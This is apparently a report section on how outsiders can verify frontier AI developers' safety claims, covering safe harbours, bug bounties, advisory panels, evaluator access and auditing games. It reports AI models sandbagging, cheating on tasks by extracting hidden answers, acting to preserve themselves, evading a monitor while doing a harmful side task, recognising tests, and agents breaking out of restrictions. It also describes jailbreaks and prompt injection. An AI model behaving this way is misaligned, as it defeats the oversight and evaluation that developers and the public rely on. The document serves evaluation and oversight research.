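Testing safeguards means asking a model for things that the company forbids, so an honest tester can look like an attacker. The terms of service usually make no exception for testers and allow the company to close their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney gave no warning or refunds, and the artist's costs soon reached hundreds of dollars.

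It is hard to know how much research these rules prevent. Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and their evidence comes mostly from people who did the research anyway. But they describe researchers choosing milder subjects or sharing results only with friends because they were unsure what the company would do. Losing an account could also disrupt a researcher's other projects that depend on it.

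Some terms also restrict benchmarking, the routine measurement of how well a model performs. Abraham and Bucknall count six of their nine companies as restricting it, but only Cohere does so explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI prohibit certain competitive uses, and a company could stretch such a rule to cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a rule, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Because OpenAI is a direct competitor, this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

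*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds that the terms for using LLMs usually become stricter over time. It gives the example of AI systems for job interviews and police interviews, which academics can't test with some models because the terms rule out the whole subject. It proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

Companies also run access programmes for researchers, which avoid some of the uncertainty. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic grant this access project by project, require a new application each time, and don't disclose the terms governing publication. Researchers who expect to reapply have a reason to soften their criticism.

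### Safe harbours for honest testers

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other users' data alone. In the United States, it would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend testers' accounts, or at least to restore them after a fair appeal.

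A criminal could not gain legal protection just by claiming to be a researcher, because the legal promise covers only people who follow its rules. The technical promise is harder to design, because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows who is behind it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. This would help with many studies, but it would spoil a test of the company's monitoring, which is meant to catch misuse by strangers. An appeals process seems better for such tests, because the company would treat the tester like anyone else and reinstate the account afterwards.

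Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours if testers follow established good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. A company's promise of safe harbour can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

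Companies have adopted parts of the idea. In 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour for security work to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

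In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service, and to support them if third parties sue. The safe harbour covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and HackerOne advises that a company should not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. In the announcement, HackerOne did not name any company that had adopted the safe harbour. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the bounty policy it posted there in May 2026 limits its promise not to sue to researchers who acted in good faith "in our sole determination", and puts jailbreaks out of scope.

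The EU has obtained a broader commitment through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable public models. This access goes well beyond an ordinary API because it includes the chain of thought, where one exists, and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The companies also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

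These terms would solve several of the problems above, but they apply only in limited cases. Each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and doesn't have to provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. The code doesn't seem to protect someone who opens an account and starts testing.

### Bug bounties

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, and software companies have long used them for security. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty covers problems such as prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker takes over a user's AI agent. An attack of this kind qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This rule keeps out flukes, but it also excludes some attacks worth knowing about. An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

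OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company handles some of them privately. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current filters, so they can be much surer what they are testing and have less reason to fear a ban. People outside the programme can report such jailbreaks through Anthropic's public form.

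Bug bounty programmes probably make the products safer, and they give skilled attackers a reason to tell the company first, but they do less for public verification. Participants in Anthropic's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the flaw. There is good reason to keep a working method for extracting weapons information secret. There is less obvious reason to stop participants from reporting, once the flaw is fixed, that a universal jailbreak existed, which model it worked on, and how long the fix took.

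## Advisory panels and what their members can check

Companies also ask outsiders for advice, sometimes long before a product comes out. An advisory panel is a group of outside experts that a company picks to comment on its plans, usually without any power to decide. Panels differ from official bodies such as the EU's scientific panel on AI, which has legal powers. Members may learn things that no reader of a system card could, so a panel looks like a promising way to check a developer's claims. Four questions help to tell whether it is:

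- What do the members see?
- Who chooses what they discuss?
- May they publish their views?
- Does the company have to answer?

Panel members are unlikely to find a mistake in a safety determination unless they see the relevant evidence and can raise subjects the company hasn't. Their right to publish and the company's duty to answer affect what happens after they find one.

A company can consult an advisory panel at length without letting its members check anything. Consultation usually starts with a briefing that the company writes. Members can object that a plan is unwise even when everything in the briefing is true, and such objections are often useful. But they probably won't notice a false number in the briefing unless they can see the data behind it.

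### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an unusually well-informed panel. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) describes the board's "unparalleled view" of products that Axon was still only considering. Nine of the board's 12 members signed it, including Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

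In 2022 the board was considering a small pilot of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where a drone might save an officer from firing a gun. It had spent about a year on the proposal, according to Protocol's reporting, as summarised in flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need. They had also begun writing a public report.

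On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and activate them using AI-powered surveillance. Axon had given the board two days' notice. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said in The Markup's *Axon's ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones* (2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Smith argued that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the plan.

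The board was well placed to judge whether the plan was wise. It had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance, and the members who resigned saw no realistic chance that the drones would solve the problem of mass shootings. They could reach these views without test data. Their statement doesn't mention tests of the drone, and they would have needed different evidence to check a claim about, say, how often it would hit a bystander.

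The members could, however, verify better than anyone else whether Axon had kept its promise to consult them, and they knew firsthand that it had not.

### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI set up an expert council in October 2025 to advise on how products such as ChatGPT affect people's emotions and mental health. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* describes eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), members give advice, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI through regular check-ins and meetings. Before forming the council, OpenAI had informally consulted some of them about which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents whose teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says it remains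 responsible for the decisions it makes.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that it could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

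The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that could mean up to 12 million misclassified minors. The Decoder doesn't say whether the council saw the 12% figure. Members could predict without it that some teenagers would get through, but they would have needed their own evidence to check a claim from OpenAI that the error rate was, say, only 2%.

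A test with 100 teenagers could have exposed such a mistake. The council would verify their ages and have them use ChatGPT normally. At an error rate of 12%, the system would misclassify about 12 of them as adults. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of 12 or more errors would be below one in 100,000. The council would have to recruit the teenagers itself, because a company could pick users who are easy to classify. OpenAI's description of the council does not provide for members to run such a test.

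*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI postponed adult mode and then put it on hold indefinitely. According to Android Authority, OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists three groups that had pushed back, so the council may have influenced the decision, but it is hard to know how much.

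OpenAI later listed only six council members on the same web page, with no explanation. Readers can't tell whether the other two resigned in protest or no longer had time.

In October 2026 a watchdog group with no special relationship to OpenAI concluded that some of the guardrails in a related product, ChatGPT for Teens, didn't work as intended, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). For checking whether guardrails work, being able to try the product may be more useful than a seat on a council.

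### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has the final say on whether the company releases new models such as Astra, according to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Advisory panels lack this power. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

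Committee members can have jobs elsewhere and publicly express strong views of their own. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models from human feedback, joined in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over the next three years.

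But the committee is part of OpenAI, so its approval is part of the safety determination that outsiders want to check. The public also sees very little of its work. When the article appeared on 11 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions. Astra's release on 3 September would have looked the same to the public whether the committee had examined Astra thoroughly and had several mistakes corrected, or had skimmed a summary and approved the release. Christiano seems to recognise the problem, since he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

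The committee also depends on what staff are willing to tell it. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026), while the researchers say they acted within the company's norms.

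Outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the firings. The concern about fear matters either way, because a committee that gets its information from management needs some other way to hear about mistakes that management missed or played down. OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations on-site access in November, but it isn't clear whether the letter or the committee influenced that decision.

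### The case for panels

Defenders of panels can reasonably say that a panel's main purpose is to bring in expertise early, when the design is still easy to change, rather than to verify claims. By the time an outside evaluator receives a nearly finished model, the company may have spent months on the design and announced a launch date.

The Axon board is good evidence for this. Its former members say it influenced Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data. They may have overestimated their influence, but they wrote this while resigning in anger, so they had little reason to flatter the company.

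OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI measured this itself, but clinicians probably know things about suicidal patients that software engineers don't.

Advice is less useful once a company has made up its mind. OpenAI consulted its council about adult mode three months after announcing it, and Axon announced the school drones just after its advisory board had rejected a much more cautious version. Both companies heard relevant objections from their experts and initially went ahead anyway.

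Members can also resign to put pressure on a company that ignores them. Axon's advisory board did this about as effectively as a panel can. Nine members resigned together, publicly explained why and disclosed how they had voted. Axon halted the project within four days of announcing it, though other public criticism may have contributed.

But resignation has serious drawbacks as a sanction. The nine lost their access to information about Axon's future products, which they had considered valuable to legislators and activists as well as to Axon. They also could no longer object from inside when Axon bought a maker of military drones, as The Markup reported the year after they resigned. And people will rarely resign over a small or uncertain mistake. The members had stayed when Axon rejected the board's advice before.

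Outsiders also learn less from a resignation than from a published finding. They learn that someone with inside knowledge has lost confidence, but they can't check the reasons unless the member is free to give them. A member bound by a strict confidentiality agreement might be able to say only that they have left.

### How a panel could find an error

OpenAI announced another panel in September 2026, and its subject makes checking much easier. The announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an independent group that will guide the review and communication of AI results in mathematics. A new OpenAI model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. A mathematician with a complete proof can look for a mistake in it without knowing how many other proofs the model tried and abandoned. Someone reviewing a safety determination needs to know about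 the other tests, because a reassuring result on one means much less if the model did alarmingly well on another and nobody told the panel.

Take OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. To have a reasonable chance of finding an error in it, a panel would need the scores, pass marks and internal reasoning that the system card left out. It would also need:

- a list of all the relevant tests OpenAI ran, with the dates on which it set the pass marks
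- transcripts of the model's attempts, chosen by the panel
- private conversations with the staff involved, especially any who disagreed
- at least one member who knows how such tests go wrong, and enough paid time to do the work
- the results before release, while the company can still change its decision.

A part-time panel could do some of these checks. Its members might read 20 transcripts in a day or two, and could find that the model failed because it lacked a tool that a real attacker would have. They could also check the dates to see whether OpenAI moved a pass mark after seeing the score. Rerunning the tests or trying to get better results from the model takes much more work, and a panel would probably need a budget to hire an evaluator.

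The panel would also need to be able to add subjects to the agenda. If a company asks only whether its safeguards against misuse are adequate, the members may never get to ask whether the model itself could act against its developers' intentions.

Finding an error does not ensure that anyone corrects it. The panel should be able to publish its conclusion without the company's consent, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and the company should have to reply in writing before it releases the model. Otherwise a member who finds a mistake can only argue in private or resign, and the company can probably expect that most members won't resign over one disputed test.

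## Access to the model: versions, internals and time

An evaluator who works with the developer can do much more than someone with an ordinary API account. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access: black-box access is the most limited, grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access lets the tester see and modify the whole model. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside testers often had only black-box access, which wasn't enough to judge a model well, partly because black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing a model by its outputs to doing biology without a microscope.

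The grades are broad. A tester who can turn off the filters and read the chain of thought still has only black-box access under the usual definitions, but can learn far more than a member of the public. So it helps to ask what mistake each kind of access prevents.

### What each kind of access corrects

A version of the model without refusal training prevents testers from mistaking a refusal for inability. If they can also switch the filters on and off, they can run the same attack both ways and find out whether the filters or the model stopped it.

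The chain of thought helps testers judge why a model did something. Anthropic measured how much this can matter when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. It gave the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and told it to finish both without alerting another AI model that was monitoring it. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.5% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 43% of the time when Anthropic hid the reasoning. A model that had learned to keep its plans out of its chain of thought would be harder to catch. For this reason, METR (2026) credits OpenAI for avoiding training its models against their chains of thought, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions.

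Seeing a model's output probabilities reduces the random error in a test. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it gives the right answer a 60% probability on each of 100 multiple-choice questions. A tester who sees the probabilities can read off the 60%, while one who sees only the answers will record a score near 60%, with a standard error of about five points (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049). Probabilities help more with rare events. If a model begins a forbidden answer on average once in 100,000 tries, a tester would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it happen, but could find the probability with one query.

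This works best for short answers. A harmful reply can take too many forms for anyone to add up all their probabilities. A model that reasons before answering may also reach a different conclusion each time, so the tester still has to take samples.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Testers hope to find information in them that doesn't appear in the model's answers or reasoning. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects patterns in the activations, such as those that tend to accompany dishonest statements. They can also "steer" the model by shifting its activations in a chosen direction and observing how its behaviour changes. Full white-box access also includes gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input or the weights. Testers can use gradients to search for backdoors.

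Fine-tuning helps evaluators avoid underestimating what a model can do. Training the model on a few examples of good work may reveal an ability that prompting missed, either because the prompts were poor or because the model deliberately underperformed.

All these methods work better on a fixed version of the model, because a silent update during testing can confuse the results. Repeating a test later also requires access to the same version. Keeping the version fixed can conflict with testing before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model may change significantly in the last few weeks before release, so a long test may describe a version that is never released.

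### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these methods into three access levels, which also cover testing time and information about the model. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, versions without refusals, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data, output probabilities, the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning methods, direct access to the filters |
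| Information | System prompt, broad training topics, statements about internal results, how the filters are built and perform | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | Full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

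The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't precisely define the term. The code mentions three standards that could count as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to their levels 1, 2 and 3, and treat level 1 as the minimum.

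Charnock and colleagues justify such a demanding minimum partly by arguing that companies that sign the code already have to show evaluators the chain of thought and the least protected version after release, and that doing so earlier should carry similar risks and costs. Their reading of the code is reasonable, but they acknowledge that others could interpret it differently. They also relied on public information about what companies provide, which may be incomplete.

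The time requirement may be the most demanding part of level 1. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, fix faulty ones or repeat those that failed. Deeper access doesn't make up for a short deadline, because evaluators need more time to use it. A longer deadline takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release, which is a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors.

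In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model, or more than 20 business days for an evaluation. They thought level 2 access was "clearly within reach" because it was unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably deal with any that remained.

The scheme suggests the least access for models that pose low risk, but low risk is often the claim that the evaluator is supposed to check. Someone other than the developer should therefore probably decide which models qualify.

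### Can testers find what someone has hidden?

Researchers study the value of deeper access with auditing games, in which one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a game Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams with different access searched a model for a hidden objective, and three found it. But the game included no models without a hidden objective, so it didn't test how often the teams would report one that wasn't there.

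*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with partners. One team prepared five models, two of which would sandbag, or underperform, on some tests. The other three would not, though two of them behaved in odd but harmless ways. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

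In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, send any prompts they liked and examine activations, but they couldn't train the models. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They identified one of the two that were sandbagging but missed the other, which was the only model they felt confident about deploying. For each of the three that weren't sandbagging, they put the probability of sandbagging above 90%. One of these was essentially a copy of the small model they were using as an honest baseline.

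A probe of that model's activations had correctly shown strong signs of deception across many tests. But probes had also reacted to harmless behavior in other models, and the investigators had no good way to correct for this. They therefore gave the probes little weight, and access to the activations did not give them good enough reason to conclude that the model was deceptive.

In the second phase, the investigators got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They trained the sandbagger they had missed on a single worked example of a test question, and its scores rose sharply. They raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also dropped their accusation against one innocent model. But they lost confidence in their case against the sandbagger they had already caught, so they finished with two right out of five, slightly worse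 than guessing. They hadn't had time to train that model on hacking puzzles, the one test where it underperformed. Later analysis found that this training would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, because it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, in some cases by ten points. This hardly matters for many safety claims. If a developer says a model can't carry out a cyberattack, testers need to know how well it does after training, but they don't have to prove that it was sandbagging before. They do have to check that the training didn't simply teach it the answers. In tic-tac-toe against a predictable opponent, for example, the models could win every time by copying the moves in the training example.

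The game was small, with one team of investigators and two sandbagging models built from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that deliberately trained underperformance may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model does strategically, without being trained to. On the other hand, a model that sandbagged strategically might reveal it in its chain of thought, since it would have to reason about underperforming, which the models in the game did not need to do.

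*AuditBench* compares investigators' tools more systematically, and its results complicate the case for looking inside models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model through an ordinary chat interface, usually with one extra tool, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

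With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used another AI model to write a wide variety of prompts, and they let the agent do things that a chat window doesn't, such as write the start of the model's answer. White-box tools helped less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the hardest they lowered it by about four percentage points. One white-box tool, which was meant to steer models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Models often responded to it by claiming faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

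Access to internals helped more in some individual cases. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, chat alone exposed the bias in one of 16 runs, while a tool that describes activations in words exposed it in 14. But two of the black-box tools each exposed it in 15.

The agent's lack of skill may explain part of the result. One white-box tool picked up signs of competitive programming tests in a model whose hidden flaw was cheating on such tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A human expert might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues also used one base model for their main results, and gave it narrow, artificial flaws that may be easier to find than natural ones. The scoring was generous too, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without a penalty, while an evaluator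 who published nine false accusations would lose much of their credibility.

Taylor and colleagues looked for hidden abilities, while Sheshadri and colleagues looked for hidden tendencies. Together, the two studies suggest that an evaluator with limited time should ask for fine-tuning and a flexible way of prompting the model before asking for its activations. This order could change as tools for reading activations improve.

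### What evaluators get in practice

Anthropic gave AISI and Apollo Research access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, but according to Charnock and colleagues they had less than a week. AISI's access began on 22 September 2025. Anthropic says both organisations sent summaries of their findings "on fairly short notice", and both called their findings early or preliminary. AISI reported, for example, that the model acted to preserve itself about half as often as its predecessor, Sonnet 4, but said it was still working to make the scenarios more realistic.

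Neither organisation tested the final model. Anthropic says it shared late snapshots and found no significant differences between them and the released version on the traits that anyone had studied. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for that finding.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

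METR's time horizon estimate depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

Looking inside the model probably wouldn't have solved this problem. METR needed longer tasks that were harder to cheat on, and those take time to build. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement seems sensible, but part of the evidence came from the company whose claim METR was checking.

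AISI got a much clearer result from its tests of OpenAI's later models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's models attacked it with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

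This fits OpenAI's own conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of this, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulated network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

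The Critical rating is an unusual claim to check because it means the model is dangerous, and a few successful attacks are enough to support that. OpenAI also claimed that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra, but a test with the cyber safeguards switched off can't confirm or refute this. AISI warns that its results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

A test can also be too hard to show a difference between models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges on one set of cyber tests, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the Elite challenges. An evaluator with time for only the Elite challenges would have found no difference between them.

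### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation, without prompting, in 16.6% of AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. In Apollo's tests, 58% of Sonnet 4.5's responses referred unambiguously to being evaluated. Apollo recorded strategic deception in 0% of cases, but couldn't rule out that this was partly because the model knew it was being tested. Apollo also found evidence that the model deliberately underperformed when it saw hints that a high score would lead its developers to remove knowledge from it.

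Evaluators can read the chain of thought and discard every run in which the model mentions a test, but Anthropic points out that this works only if the model always mentions a test when it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. In 100 runs, it recognises the test 80 times but mentions it only 40 times. It will misbehave in about two of the 20 runs in which it doesn't recognise the test, so the raw rate is 2%. Discarding the 40 runs in which it mentions the test raises the rate to 2 in 60, or 3.3%, still only a third of the true 10%.

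Other kinds of access have the same weakness. Output probabilities measure the model's behaviour under test more precisely, but it may behave differently in use. A fixed version lets a second evaluator repeat the experiment, but the model may recognise the test again. Removing the safeguards doesn't make a contrived scenario more realistic. Fine-tuning can reveal what a model is able to do, but because it changes the model, it is less useful for finding out what the original would do.

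Access to a model's internals allows a more direct approach. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns in Sonnet 4.5's activations that seemed to represent the idea that a scenario was fake, and found that they had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed such patterns to make the model treat the tests as real, it misbehaved more often in some tests, mostly by going along with harmful requests. But even in the worst case, it behaved no worse than the earlier models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of the model's apparent improvement, but not all of it.

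This is probably the best argument so far for giving evaluators access to activations, because answers and transcripts alone could not have provided this evidence. But the size of the effect depended on the scenario and on which pattern the researchers suppressed, and they can't be sure they found all the relevant patterns. Anthropic also ran the study on its own model. An outside evaluator would need white-box access and much more than a week to repeat it.

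Longer testing periods would help evaluators build more realistic tests, but they may not be enough for future models. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If a later model behaves much better, the training may have worked, or the model may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't tell which, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

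## Access to the company: records, staff and unreleased systems

A thorough and correct evaluation of a model can still give people the wrong idea about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a finding about one part of a company as if it described the whole. They argue that auditors should therefore examine the whole company and treat each model as part of the evidence.

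### How a correct finding can mislead

Assessors can miss risks if they test only a developer's best-behaved system, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. A developer usually has many models, including research models, previews for partners, versions trained for a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, tests of OpenAI's public products would have missed the danger behind the Hugging Face incident.

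Settings can also change after a test (configuration drift). Suppose an evaluator finds that an office assistant is safe when it can only read files, and a month later the developer lets it send email. The model's weights are the same, but an attacker who plants instructions in a document might now get the assistant to email confidential files to a stranger. Smaller changes can matter too, such as a looser filter or a rule that sends some users to a different model.

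A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts seems safe when tested alone. An attacker might split a forbidden task into ten harmless-looking requests and send each from a different account. The model and the filter both handle each request correctly, so separate tests of them find no fault, but the attacker can put the ten answers together. Testing the parts separately can also overstate the risk, because strong controls can make a dangerous model fairly safe to use.

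Finally, a company may have a secure product but insecure internal systems. It might protect its API with authentication, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the servers that store its model weights more exposed. A thief who copies the weights from those servers can bypass the product's defences. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

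They say that errors like these are not rare, but they describe the errors in general terms and don't document an audit as an example of each. So their argument is better evidence of how such errors can happen than of how often they do.

### What company records can test

To avoid these mistakes, an outsider needs evidence that no amount of access to a single model provides.

| Evidence | Claim it can test | What would count against the claim |
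|---|---|---|
| Unredacted risk report | The public version describes the risk fairly | A hidden passage that weakens the published conclusion |
| Internal test logs | The developer tested properly and reported the results fairly | Faulty runs, or an alarming test missing from the system card |
| Incident records | The safeguards work in everyday use | Serious incidents that the company did not disclose |
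| Training data samples | The developer filtered out dangerous material | Dangerous material that got through the filter |
| Compute allocation | The developer has disclosed all its major models | Heavy use of computing power that no listed project explains |
| Decision records | The company followed its safety framework | A sign-off dated after the release |
| Staff interviews | Staff follow the written procedures | Staff who describe skipping a check |
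| Models used only inside the company | The risk assessment covers internal use | A more capable model with fewer safeguards |

Test logs can change the meaning of a published score. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, or 30%. The logs might show that in ten of the failures, the simulated computer crashed before the model could start. The model would then have solved 12 of the 30 tasks it attempted, or 40%.

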